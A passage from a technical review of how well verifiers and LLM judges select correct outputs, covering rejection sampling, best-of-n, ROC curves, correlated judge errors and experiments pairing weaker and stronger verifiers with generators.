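| 100 | 63.4% | 15.3% | 57.1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 15.4% | 90.1% |

With ten candidates, the two verifiers' chances of success differ by less than two percentage points, although one has an FPR fifty times that of the other. Iyengar proves that with n candidates, false positives reduce the chance of success by at most n × FPR, so their effect becomes noticeable only in large batches.

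False negatives do less damage, as Stroebl and colleagues point out, because the user can keep sampling until the verifier accepts a correct candidate. Halving both rates in the last column, to a TPR of 0.45 and an FPR of 0.0005, leaves the ceiling at 90% but raises the average number of draws in rejection sampling from 100 to about 200. Stroebl and colleagues single out proof checkers as verifiers without false positives, which makes the ceiling 100% however rarely the generator succeeds. A verifier could conceivably reject every correct solution to some problem, but they consider it unclear whether this happens in practice.

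The ceiling also limits what a weak generator can achieve. If a stronger model's first attempts are correct more often than the weak model's accepted candidates, the weak model cannot catch up by sampling more. It needs a better verifier or a higher p.

#### Late acceptances

Problems differ in difficulty, so each has its own p and ceiling. Suppose half of a user's problems have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.01, and the verifier has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05 on both. The user draws candidates for each problem until the verifier accepts one. Answers accepted on the first draw are right 86% of the time. By the eleventh draw, almost all the easy problems already have an accepted answer, and answers accepted on that draw are right only 17% of the time. Stroebl and colleagues also found that false positives on programming problems became more common with more attempts, even though the attempts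 were independent, because the remaining problems were the hard ones.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the share of accepted solutions that are wrong as (1 − p)·FPR divided by the share of candidates that pass. If a problem yields its first accepted solution only after about n attempts, about 1/n of candidates pass, so the share of accepted solutions that are wrong grows roughly in proportion to n. When human experts rechecked accepted solutions, they found more false positives among problems that had needed more attempts. A large number of attempts before acceptance is therefore a warning sign that users can see without any extra checking.

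### Verifiers that score on a scale

If a verifier gives scores, the user can exceed the ceiling of a particular cut-off by raising the cut-off. The verifier's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the TPR on the vertical axis against the FPR on the horizontal axis for every possible cut-off. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the verifier rejects everything, and ends at the top right, where it accepts everything. Random scores give a straight diagonal line.

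Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that for a given problem with right and wrong answers, the accuracy of both rejection sampling and best-of-n depends only on p and the ROC curve. The ratio TPR/FPR at a cut-off is the slope of a straight line from the bottom-left corner to that point on the curve. As the cut-off rises, the point slides towards the corner, and the slope of the line approaches the slope of the curve itself at the corner. Call this slope m. With unlimited sampling, the accuracy of both methods approaches

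m·p / (m·p + 1 − p).

This is Bayes' rule again, with m in place of TPR/FPR. It describes the usual case, in which the TPR falls to zero along with the FPR. If instead some correct candidates score higher than every wrong one, the accuracy approaches 100%.

#### Three invented verifiers

Take a generator with p = 0.05 and a verifier that passes 90% of correct candidates and 20% of wrong ones. Two other verifiers pass exactly the same candidates, but also mark some of them "excellent". The careful grader gives this mark to 30% of correct candidates and 0.1% of wrong ones. The gullible grader gives it to no correct candidates and to 1% of wrong ones, perhaps because they contain an impressive phrase. Best-of-n with random tie-breaking is then right this often:

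| Candidates (n) | Pass or fail only | Careful grader | Gullible grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| 10 | 17.9% | 24.7% | 16.8% |
| 100 | 19.1% | 77.9% | 7.7% |
| 1,000 | 19.1% | 94.0% | under 0.1% |

With two candidates, it would take a very large test to tell these verifiers apart. With 1,000, one verifier nearly always picks a right answer and another nearly always picks a wrong one. This is because so few candidates get the top score that a small batch rarely contains any, while a large batch usually does, and the verifier picks from those.

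A common summary of a ROC curve is the area under it, which equals the chance that a random correct candidate scores higher than a random wrong one. Dorner and colleagues show that this area and p together fix the accuracy of best-of-2:

p² + 2p(1 − p) × area.

The areas for the three verifiers are 0.85, 0.88 and 0.85. A high area is good evidence that a verifier selects well in best-of-2, but weak evidence that it does so in best-of-1,000.

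Dorner and colleagues prove that, whatever accuracy a user has measured up to some n, there are verifiers that would produce nearly the same measurements but whose accuracy would then fall to 0% as n grows, and others whose accuracy would rise to 100%. If a higher score always means an output is more likely to be correct, accuracy can't fall, but it could still stay where it is, rise to 100%, or end up anywhere in between.

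They also tested the theory on models by sampling 1,000 answers to individual problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. They estimated the ROC curves and closely predicted the accuracy of both methods. On one question, several verifiers gave almost identical results up to n = 3 and then separated. Over the whole of GSM8K, verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters performed equally well until the amount of sampling increased. Someone running only a small pilot could therefore have wrongly concluded that verifier size made no difference.

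The theory needs a separate ROC curve for each problem, and pooling candidates from many problems can make a verifier look better than it is. Iyengar found this with a model that scored software patches. The area under the ROC curve was 0.79 over all candidates but 0.75 within a single task, because the model gave higher scores on easier tasks. That difference in scores helps to sort tasks but not to choose between two patches for the same task.

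#### Rejection sampling and best-of-n at equal compute

With the careful grader, accuracy also depends on the method of selection. A user who keeps drawing until a candidate is graded "excellent" (rejection sampling) needs 63 draws on average and is right 94% of the time. Best-of-63 uses the same number of draws but is right only about 65% of the time, because in 36% of its batches no candidate is "excellent" and it returns a lesser one. In other batches an "excellent" candidate arrives early and the remaining draws are mostly wasted.

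Dorner and colleagues prove that rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of draws if the verifier's ROC curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right. This holds when a higher score always indicates a better chance of being correct. As the number of draws grows, both methods approach the same accuracy. In their experiments, rejection sampling was more accurate at low compute, and best-of-n caught up as compute increased. Best-of-n remains popular because the number of draws is known in advance and they can all run at once.

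The same condition determines when overoptimisation can occur. If candidates are either right or wrong and the curve is concave, best-of-n never gets worse as n grows. The gullible grader violates this condition because its highest mark is a sign of a wrong answer. Best-of-n accuracy with this grader peaks at 17% with 13 candidates and then declines.

### How far best-of-n moves the output distribution

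Many outputs are better or worse by degrees, and for these researchers often ask how far selection has moved the outputs away from what the generator normally writes. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each selected output, take the number of times more likely selection has made it, take the natural logarithm, and average over the selected outputs. The standard expression for best-of-n is

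KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n.

It follows from a short calculation:

1. Give each output a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the generator's outputs that score lower. Ordinary outputs are spread evenly over the ranks.
2. Choosing the best of n makes an output of rank u more likely by a factor of n·u^(n−1). For the highest-scoring outputs this factor is n.
3. The logarithm of the factor is log n + (n − 1)·log u. Among selected outputs, log u averages −1/n, which gives the expression.

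The result is 0.19 for n = 2, 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000, so the divergence grows slowly.

The calculation is exact when scores vary continuously, so that no output repeats and no scores tie. Real language models have finitely many outputs of a given length, and some are quite likely. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the expression is then only an upper bound, although many earlier papers had treated it as an equality. The error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely output, which is negligible for long answers because they almost never repeat word for word.

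For short answers the error can be large. Suppose a generator writes 0 or 1 with equal probability and the verifier prefers 1. Selection can at most double the probability of 1, so the divergence never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69). But the expression gives 5.9 for n = 1,000. Beirami and colleagues found a similar discrepancy for a model answering "What is the capital of France?", even when n was only about 20.

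They also bound how often a best-of-n output outscores a fresh one from the same generator. The comparison involves n + 1 draws, and each is equally likely to score highest, so the win rate is at most n/(n + 1). In their examples, best-of-n achieved a higher win rate than rejection sampling for the same divergence. This doesn't contradict Dorner and colleagues, who held the number of draws constant. A user may prefer best-of-n to stay close to the generator's normal behaviour, or rejection sampling to use fewer draws.

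Neither the divergence nor this win rate depends on whether the scores are right. A verifier that gave each output an arbitrary fixed score would shift the distribution just as far, and the outputs it selected would win just as often by those scores, but they would be no better.

### Best-of-n with an imperfect reward model

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, connect the error in the scores to the quality of the chosen output. Let ε be the reward model's typical error (the root of its mean squared error) on the generator's ordinary outputs, with rewards between 0 and 1. They compare best-of-n with an ideal way of answering and prove that, apart from constant factors, its shortfall in true reward is at most

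C·log(1/ε)/n + √n·ε.

C measures how much more often the ideal gives good outputs than the generator does. If the ideal is the generator restricted to its correct answers, and 5% of its answers are correct, then C = 20. This part of the bound shrinks as n grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good output.

The other part grows with n. Best-of-n can make an output up to n times as likely, even a rare one that the reward model badly overrates. The wrong answers that the gullible grader marks "excellent" are under 1% of the generator's outputs, so they barely affect its average error, but best-of-n usually selects one of them from a batch of 1,000. The average error of the outputs that best-of-n selects can be up to √n times the typical error ε.

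The best n balances the two parts and is roughly (C/ε)^(2/3). The guaranteed shortfall is then proportional to ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-n can do no better for any n. Reducing ε by a factor of 1,000 therefore improves this guarantee only by a factor of 100. They also prove that no selection method can guarantee a shortfall much below √C·ε, however much it samples, so the verifier's errors set a limit here too.

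Best-of-n comes close to that limit if no output is vastly more likely under the ideal than under the generator. The example of correct answers meets this condition, because each correct answer is 20 times as likely under the ideal.

To reach the limit more generally, Huang and colleagues propose InferenceTimePessimism. It draws n candidates and uses their scores to calculate a threshold. It then draws a fresh batch and accepts each candidate with a probability that rises with how far its score exceeds the threshold, stopping at the first acceptance. The highest-scoring candidate is therefore not always chosen. A separate setting limits how much more likely the method can make any output, so increasing n does not keep raising the chance of selecting rare, overrated outputs. The guarantee holds for every sufficiently large n, but the best setting depends on C and ε, which users generally don't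 know.

These worst-case results show that a small average error does not rule out overoptimisation. They do not show how often it happens with actual reward models, which later experiments measured.

### Votes and panels with correlated errors

Several verifiers combined can reach a ratio such as 891 if their mistakes are independent. Suppose each has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05, a ratio of 18, and the user keeps a candidate only if all of them accept it. With independent mistakes, the ratios multiply, so two verifiers give 18² = 324, which is too low, and three give 18³ = 5,832, which is well above 891.

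Now suppose that 1% of wrong candidates fool every verifier, perhaps because they contain a widespread misconception. The verifiers' other mistakes are independent, and each still has an FPR of 0.05 overall. At p = 0.01, the accuracy of the accepted candidates is:

| Verifiers that must all accept | Independent mistakes | 1% of wrong candidates fool every verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
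| 2 | 77% | 41% |
| 3 | 98% | 42% |

A third verifier adds almost nothing in the last column. No number of verifiers can lower the combined FPR below 1%, so even if they never rejected a correct candidate, the ratio could not exceed 100 and the accuracy could not exceed about 50%.

In this example the correlation between any two verifiers' mistakes on wrong candidates is 0.19, which is realistic. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average of 0.21 among ten LLM judges that chose the better of two answers. They convert this into an effective number of judges. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the average of their votes varies as much as the average of

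n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. For ten judges and ρ = 0.21 this is about 3.5. As n grows, it approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. Hossain and colleagues warn that the number measures lost information and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

The loss was worse in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), where nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. The correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. With that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% if they had been independent. Kohli took the majority of 100 human annotators as the right answer and deliberately included many items that people disagreed on. Some of the shared "errors" may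 therefore be reasonable readings, and the correlation could be lower on questions with clear answers.

More capable judges still tend to make the same errors. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports higher correlation among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues, however, found that frontier judges from different companies shared about as many errors as those from one company, so using judges from several companies may not help much.

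The errors of frontier models and smaller open models were only weakly correlated (0.07). A mixed panel of 11 models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, compared with 1.4 for the three frontier models. Yet the three frontier models' majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel, so independence helps only if the added judges are accurate enough.

Another problem with majority voting is that it amplifies whichever verdict most judges give, even when that verdict is wrong. Iyengar shows that, with many candidates, extra votes lower the ceiling whenever they raise the FPR by a larger factor than the TPR. On answers to the mathematics problems in MATH-500, going from one judgment to a majority of nine multiplied the acceptance rate of wrong answers by 1.05 and of correct answers by 1.03. A third of the wrong answers had been accepted by at least six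 of the eight judges in the pool. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change cut the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a quarter and raised that of correct ones by 7%, and success with 64 candidates rose by 4.8 percentage points. To find out which case applies, the user has to test the judges on examples with known answers.

### Where the verifier's own ability comes in

These formulas contain p, which describes the generator, and the TPR and FPR, which describe how often the verifier accepts that generator's correct and wrong candidates. They have no term for the verifier's size or its own ability to solve the task. Two verifiers with the same rates on the same problem therefore select equally well, even if only one of them could solve it. Size affects only how much compute each check takes.

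A verifier's ability to solve the task therefore matters only because it affects the two rates. A model that can solve a problem may reject more wrong candidates by comparing them with its own answer. But if it tends to make the same mistake as the generator, it will accept that mistake, however capable it is otherwise. Extra information, such as an answer key, can also improve the rates.

The rates also depend on the generator, so a verifier that is accurate enough today may not be after the generator is upgraded. Iyengar reports that the standard tests in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by the much stronger GPT-4o. The ratio TPR/FPR is therefore at most about 67 for Vicuna's programs and about 3 for GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's accepted programs can still be more reliable, because far more of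 its programs are correct before any are filtered out. For reward models, Iyengar found that adjusting the cut-off for each generator removed the difference, but a fixed set of tests has no cut-off to adjust.

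## Experiments that pair weaker and stronger verifiers with generators

The selection formulas take the TPR and FPR as given. To study how these rates depend on the models, researchers vary the strength of the verifier, the generator or both. In most of these experiments, the verifier has no more information about the case than the generator had. A verifier "matches" its generator if the two are equally able to solve the task or, in some experiments, if they are the same size.

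### Trained verifiers for school mathematics

An early experiment of this kind came from OpenAI. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced the GSM8K problems and tried to solve them with models from the GPT-3 family, which dates from 2020. They built a verifier in three steps:

1. Train a generator briefly on worked solutions to the 7,500 training problems.
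2. Have it write 100 new solutions to each of these problems, and label each solution by whether its final answer is right.
3. Train a second model on the labels to predict the probability that a solution is correct.

On each new problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the verifier chose the best one, a method called best-of-n. With 6 billion parameters each, the generator and verifier together did slightly better than a single answer from a generator with 175 billion parameters. Verification improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger. It helped only when there were enough training problems, because a verifier trained on too few memorized their answers instead of learning to recognize correct reasoning.

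Cobbe and colleagues also varied the sizes of the generator and the verifier separately. A large generator with a small verifier solved far more problems than a small generator with a large verifier, so the generator's size mattered more. They suspected that the verifier often relied on coarse clues instead of checking the solution thoroughly. The comparison doesn't show that a small verifier selects as well as a large one, because the larger generator also gave the verifier more correct solutions to choose from.

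With the smaller models, accuracy rose up to about 400 candidates per problem and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the fall to rare wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. They could raise accuracy further by choosing the most common answer among several top-ranked solutions. This worked best with the top three to five solutions out of 100 candidates, and about the top 30 out of 3,200.

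These verifiers were trained on about 750,000 labelled solutions, which gave them many examples of the generator's typical mistakes. A verifier that started as a copy of the generator did slightly better than one that started from the original GPT-3 model, perhaps because it began with more information about how the generator writes. Most later experiments use general-purpose LLMs as judges, without this training.

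### Fifteen models in both roles

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models, each as both generator and verifier. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The problems came from 12 benchmarks and consisted of 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 questions that require reasoning about short texts. GPT-4o came out in 2024 and the newest open models in 2025, so all 15 are well behind the best models of late 2026.

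Each model wrote 64 answers to every problem. Zhou and colleagues measured how easy a problem was by the share of correct answers, averaged over the models. They then took eight answers per problem from each model, four right and four wrong where possible, and had every verifier judge them. They report the TPR, the TNR and the average of the two, called balanced accuracy. A verifier that accepts everything, rejects everything or guesses at random has a balanced accuracy of 50%.

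#### Hard problems lead to false rejections

Verifiers accepted a smaller share of correct answers on harder problems, in all three subject areas and in every model family. The share of wrong answers they rejected did not consistently rise or fall with difficulty.

The verifiers' written explanations suggest why. A verifier often solves the problem itself and compares the candidate with its own answer. On a hard problem, its own answer is more likely to be wrong, and it then rejects a correct candidate because the two don't match.

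In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The question is how likely the two bags are to end up with the same contents. Bob chooses from six balls, and the contents match if he moves either of the two that share a colour, so the answer is 2/6, or 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B, one of the smallest models in the study, answered correctly, but GPT-4o, as the verifier, calculated 1/5 and rejected the answer.

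To see how common this was, Zhou and colleagues had another model read GPT-4o's explanations. When GPT-4o rejected correct answers to hard problems, 39.1% of its explanations contained a mistake in its own solution. Such mistakes are therefore a major cause of false rejections, but more than half of the false rejections remain unexplained.

### Stronger generators make errors that are harder to detect

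When Zhou and colleagues kept the verifier the same and changed the generator, the verifier's true positive rate (TPR) rose slightly with the generator's ability, while its true negative rate (TNR) fell sharply. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison includes only problems that every generator got wrong at least once and gives each problem the same weight for every generator, so the drop isn't due to the stronger model being wrong only on harder problems.

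Weak generators often make mistakes that a verifier can spot without solving the problem. In one example, two people each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the question is how likely the sum is to be even. Llama-3.1-8B correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted those cases as even and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B rejected the answer. Zhou and colleagues had a model search 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic arithmetic errors and missing final answers, and found that such errors became rarer as generators became stronger. A strong generator's wrong answer more often follows consistently from one early mistake, such as a missed case.

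The odds formula shows how much this matters for selection. The TPRs in the study were mostly above 70%. The table assumes that the TPR is 90% for both generators and that half of each generator's answers are correct before filtering.

| | Answers by Llama-3.1-8B | Answers by Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| TNR (measured) | 68% | 17% |
| FPR | 32% | 83% |
| TPR (assumed) | 90% | 90% |
| Ratio TPR/FPR | 2.8 | 1.1 |
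| Correct before filtering (assumed) | 50% | 50% |
| Correct after filtering | 74% | 52% |

Even with a TPR of 100%, the ratios would be only 3.1 and 1.2. Raising accuracy from 50% to 90% requires a ratio of 9, so this verifier falls far short with either generator and would barely improve accuracy with the stronger one.

Stronger generators also start with higher accuracy. If 80% of Qwen3-32B's answers were correct before filtering, the same verifier would raise this to 81%. Filtering would then narrow the weaker generator's gap from 30 points to seven, because its accuracy after filtering is 74%.

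Zhou and colleagues observed a similar effect with GPT-4o as the verifier. On 181 mathematics problems of moderate difficulty, Gemma2-27B outscored Gemma2-9B by 10.3 percentage points without verification and by 2.5 points with it. Over whole subject areas, verification mostly closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger generator. A user with a good verifier may therefore do nearly as well with a smaller generator. On the same 181 problems, a small generator (Qwen3-4B) with GPT-4o as its verifier was right 95.4% of the time, compared with 95.2% for GPT-4o as the generator. GPT-4o used 193 tokens (pieces of text) per prompt for checking and 482 for solving. But Qwen3-4B was right 93.8% of the time on its own, so the verifier had few errors to remove.

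#### Small verifiers can make large generators worse

In another experiment with the same design, small verifiers sometimes lowered accuracy. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, sampled 128 answers per question and kept those that the verifier scored highest. They used base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained to follow instructions or reason at length. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the Qwen-2 family (2024) on GSM8K when the verifier judged how likely each answer was to be correct.

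| Generator | 0.5B verifier | 1.5B verifier | 7B verifier | 72B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | +3.4 | +8.4 | +13.4 | +24.9 |
| 1.5B | +5.2 | +5.3 | +11.8 | +21.6 |
| 7B | +4.9 | +5.3 | +4.7 | +11.5 |
| 72B | −4.1 | −1.5 | +1.0 | +2.4 |

"0.5B" means half a billion parameters. Larger verifiers almost always helped more, and larger generators mostly gained less. When the smallest model checked the largest one's answers, accuracy fell by 4.1 points, so picking at random from all the answers would have been better than picking at random from those the verifier preferred. By the odds formula, this happens when a verifier accepts a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. The smallest verifier also made results worse when it wrote out its reasoning and scored each answer from 1 to 10.

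The 72B generator gained little even from a verifier of its own size, because most of its answers to school mathematics questions were already right. Song and colleagues therefore also report a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest gain possible. By this measure, a rise from 90% to 95% and a rise from 50% to 75% both count as half of the possible improvement.

### When solving ability predicts verifying ability

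Several studies found that models that solve problems better also judge answers to them better. According to Zhou and colleagues' summary, *No Free Labels* (Krumdick and colleagues, 2025) found that a judge's performance varies significantly with whether it can answer the question itself. *JudgeBench* (Tan and colleagues, 2025), a test in which a judge picks the better of two answers, shows that the ability to solve problems is correlated with the ability to judge answers to the same problems.

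Averaged over all problems, Zhou and colleagues' results agree, but the relationship changes with difficulty:

- On mathematics problems that the models solved 40–50% of the time on average, verifying improved steadily with solving. The correlation was above 0.9.
- On problems that they solved 10–30% of the time, better solvers were hardly better verifiers. In mathematics, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65%, and in the other two areas it didn't improve at all. In one group of hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of about 70%.
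- On the easiest problems, several models solved nearly everything but still differed as verifiers. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both had solve rates close to 100%, and their balanced accuracy differed by about ten percentage points.

Results on the easy problems show that a verifier can solve a task as well as its generator and still be a poor judge. A model may know the right answer but accept another model's subtle mistake. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend testing strong verifiers directly instead of choosing them by their benchmark scores as solvers.

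On the hard reasoning questions, verifiers did worse than a coin toss. This can happen when they compare each candidate with their own wrong answer. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one. It rejects every correct candidate, so its TPR is 0%. It accepts the half of the wrong candidates that chose the same option, so its TNR is 50% and its balanced accuracy is 25%. With ten options, the same failure gives a balanced accuracy of 44%, because fewer wrong candidates match the verifier's answer.

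A reference answer from a reliable source removes this difficulty, because the verifier only has to decide whether two answers agree. A reference the verifier works out itself adds no information and can be wrong in the same cases as the candidate. When Zhou and colleagues told verifiers to solve each problem before judging, the effects of problem difficulty and generator strength remained.

They also tested two reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they give a verdict, and one much larger model, Qwen3-235B. The reasoning models, unlike the other verifiers, caught more wrong answers on easy problems than on hard ones. All three still rejected more correct answers on hard problems and missed more of the errors that strong generators made.

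### Where weak and strong verifiers perform alike

Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers for the same generators. The two verifiers improved accuracy by similar amounts on very easy problems, on very hard problems and with strong generators. In mathematics, neither verifier improved accuracy by more than about ten percentage points in these cases.

To see why, take the accuracy of accepted candidates from Bayes' rule and subtract p, the accuracy before filtering. With s for the share of candidates that the verifier accepts, the improvement is

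p(1 − p)(TPR − FPR) / s.

The factor p(1 − p) is small when nearly all candidates are right or nearly all are wrong, and TPR − FPR is small when the verifier accepts right and wrong candidates about equally often. If either factor is small enough, verifiers with similar rates can't improve accuracy much, so their gains can't differ much either. The exception is a verifier with an FPR close to zero, which also makes s small. Such a verifier can improve accuracy greatly even when correct candidates are very rare, but the LLM judges in these experiments had FPRs far above zero.

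The next table compares two hypothetical verifiers. The stronger one has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 30%, and the weaker one has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 50%.

| Correct before filtering | After the stronger verifier | After the weaker verifier | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.3% | 8.7% | 5.6 |
| 50% | 76.0% | 64.3% | 11.7 |
| 95% | 98.4% | 97.2% | 1.2 |

The table keeps the rates the same in every row. In practice, a hard problem also lowers both verifiers' TPR, which brings their results even closer together. A strong generator raises both verifiers' FPR towards their TPR. Zhou and colleagues found that in one subject area the weaker verifier caught more of the strongest generator's errors than GPT-4o did, but GPT-4o was still slightly better overall because it accepted more correct answers.

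A user who finds that a small verifier does as well as a large one should therefore check how much either of them helps. If the improvement is close to zero, the user can skip verification or try a different kind of verifier. Zhou and colleagues suggest measuring the balanced accuracy of both on problems with known answers, and using the larger one only if it is clearly better.

These findings don't settle how well current frontier models would verify one another's outputs. If generators and verifiers improve together, more problems become easy, which should raise the TPR, but the remaining errors should also become harder to detect. No one appears to have published a comparable grid of pairings among frontier models from 2026.

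### Models that check their own answers

When a model checks its own answers, the verifier and generator have exactly the same ability, size and information. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared self-checking with checking by another model from the same family and by a model from a different family. The study tested 37 open models with up to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks. The newest families were Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, both from 2025.

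The study's main measure, verifier gain, is the generation-verification gap that rejection sampling would reach with unlimited draws. In a test on 144 pairs of models, the predicted gains agreed well with the actual gains from rejection sampling with up to ten draws, and agreed better with ten draws than with three.

Verification helped least when models checked their own answers, somewhat more when they checked answers from other models in the same family, and most when they checked answers from other families. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, and slightly fewer from other families. Their accuracy as verifiers did not show this problem, because they also accepted more of the correct answers. A designer who chose a verifier by accuracy alone could therefore pick a strong model to check itself and gain almost nothing.

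Lu and colleagues then measured how similar two models' solutions were by converting each solution into a list of numbers representing its content and comparing the lists. The more similar the solutions, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted, even when the two models came from different families.

Some of the advantage of using a verifier from a different family may come from the choice of generators. When a strong model checks its own solutions, the generator is also strong, and its errors are hard to detect. When it checks other families, many of the generators are weaker. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that gains would be larger with weaker generators, whatever their family. The finding about similar solutions makes it less likely that this explains the whole advantage, but two strong models may also write more similar solutions than a strong and a weak one. Hossain and colleagues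 found that frontier judges from different companies also share many errors, so switching suppliers may not bring the benefit that Lu and colleagues found among open models.

#### Self-preference and self-correction

Song and colleagues saw a related bias when models scored their own answers from 1 to 10, with 10 the most common score for every model. Some of those high scores may be deserved, since a strong model's answers are often right, but it is a problem when wrong answers get high scores too. Lu and colleagues measured this problem directly with the false positive rate, which counts only wrong answers. The bias also has limits. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) cites earlier work by two of its authors in which language models could prefer a stronger model's outputs to their own.

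The two studies of self-checking seem to disagree about stronger models. Song and colleagues found that the relative gap grew with training compute, and that small models such as Qwen-2 0.5B gained nothing from most methods of self-checking. Lu and colleagues found that the strongest models gained almost nothing from checking themselves.

Training for reasoning may explain the difference. Song and colleagues used base models, whereas Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models already check their work while solving, so a second check by the same model may find few errors that the first one missed. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of solutions by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. These phrases are only a rough sign of real checking, since a model can write "wait" without finding anything.

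Comparing models before and after this training supports the explanation. Lu and colleagues found that the training greatly improved Qwen3 models' problem solving but also made them accept more of their own wrong answers. The models gained less from checking their own answers, while using them to check answers from other model families produced larger gains.

When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on answers the models themselves had accepted, then had them check the new answers, the gain fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. Coverage increased when measured with a few samples but decreased when measured with many. The models may have rejected rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones for some questions.

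### Checking without being able to solve

Song and colleagues tested self-checking on 288 small sudokus with four rows and four columns, which complexity theory suggests should be easier to check than to solve. Qwen-2 72B filled in 8.8% of them correctly, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts raised this by 17 points, to about 26%. Only the largest models in the study, with about 70 billion parameters, benefited, while the smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing. An easy check helps only if the verifier can carry it out reliably, and Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models had seen many worked checks of mathematics in training but few of sudokus.

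Lu and colleagues also found larger gains on sudokus, logic puzzles and mathematics than on questions about science, society or general knowledge. Gains were small for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), even though checking a product can take much less work than computing it. To check whether A × B = C, a program can pick a random column of numbers v and compare A × (B × v) with C × v. Lu and colleagues mistakenly explain the small gains by saying that no such shortcut exists. A model benefits from the shortcut only if it uses it, so the gain from verification depends on how the verifier checks.

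Training can teach a model to check solutions that it cannot produce. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with Hamiltonian cycles. In a network of points connected by lines, a Hamiltonian cycle is a route along the lines that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. Checking a route is easy, but no known method efficiently finds a Hamiltonian cycle in every network that has one.

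They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model from 2023, on pairs of routes in which one was a Hamiltonian cycle and the other wasn't. They compared two kinds of reward model:

- An explicit reward model calculates a score from the language model's internal representation of the route. It ranked 98.0% of new pairs correctly.
- An implicit reward model uses the language model's own probabilities as the score. The score is high if training has made the route more likely than it was before. It ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly.

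The implicit reward model is still a language model, so Razin and colleagues also tested whether it could generate Hamiltonian cycles. It produced no correct ones, even for the graphs it had trained on.

A model can be a nearly perfect verifier and still rarely generate a correct output, because its scores depend on changes in probability. An output's score is a fixed number β times the logarithm of its probability after training divided by its probability before. To score every correct output above every incorrect one by a margin δ, training needs to make correct outputs at most e^(δ/β) times more likely, which is about 148 times if δ/β = 5. A model that would have produced a correct output once in a trillion attempts might then produce one about once in seven billion, while ranking every pair correctly.

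This is the clearest case in these experiments of a verifier that cannot do the generator's task at all. The conditions were favourable, though, because the rule for a correct route is exact, the training data contained labelled examples of it, and the new networks came from the same kind of data. The verifier was 99.3% accurate in choosing between two candidates, which is weak evidence of how well it would choose the best of a thousand. The experiment also does not show that an untrained LLM judge could do the same on an unfamiliar task.

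### Recognising facts

A model that doesn't know who won a prize has no obvious way to check an answer either. Song and colleagues tested this with 3,610 trivia questions from Natural Questions. The Qwen-2 models answered between 7% and 41% of them correctly, depending on size, and filtering by their own verdicts changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Lu and colleagues also found that verification helped little on questions about knowledge.

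People can often recognise a name they couldn't recall, and Davidson and colleagues found something similar in language models. They invented facts, such as a cure called "Hoibalbali" for a disease called "Blue Striped Axzazari", so that no model could have seen them before. They trained eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on ten differently worded sentences about each fact. At several points during training, they asked each model to name the cure, confirm the right cure and reject a wrong one.

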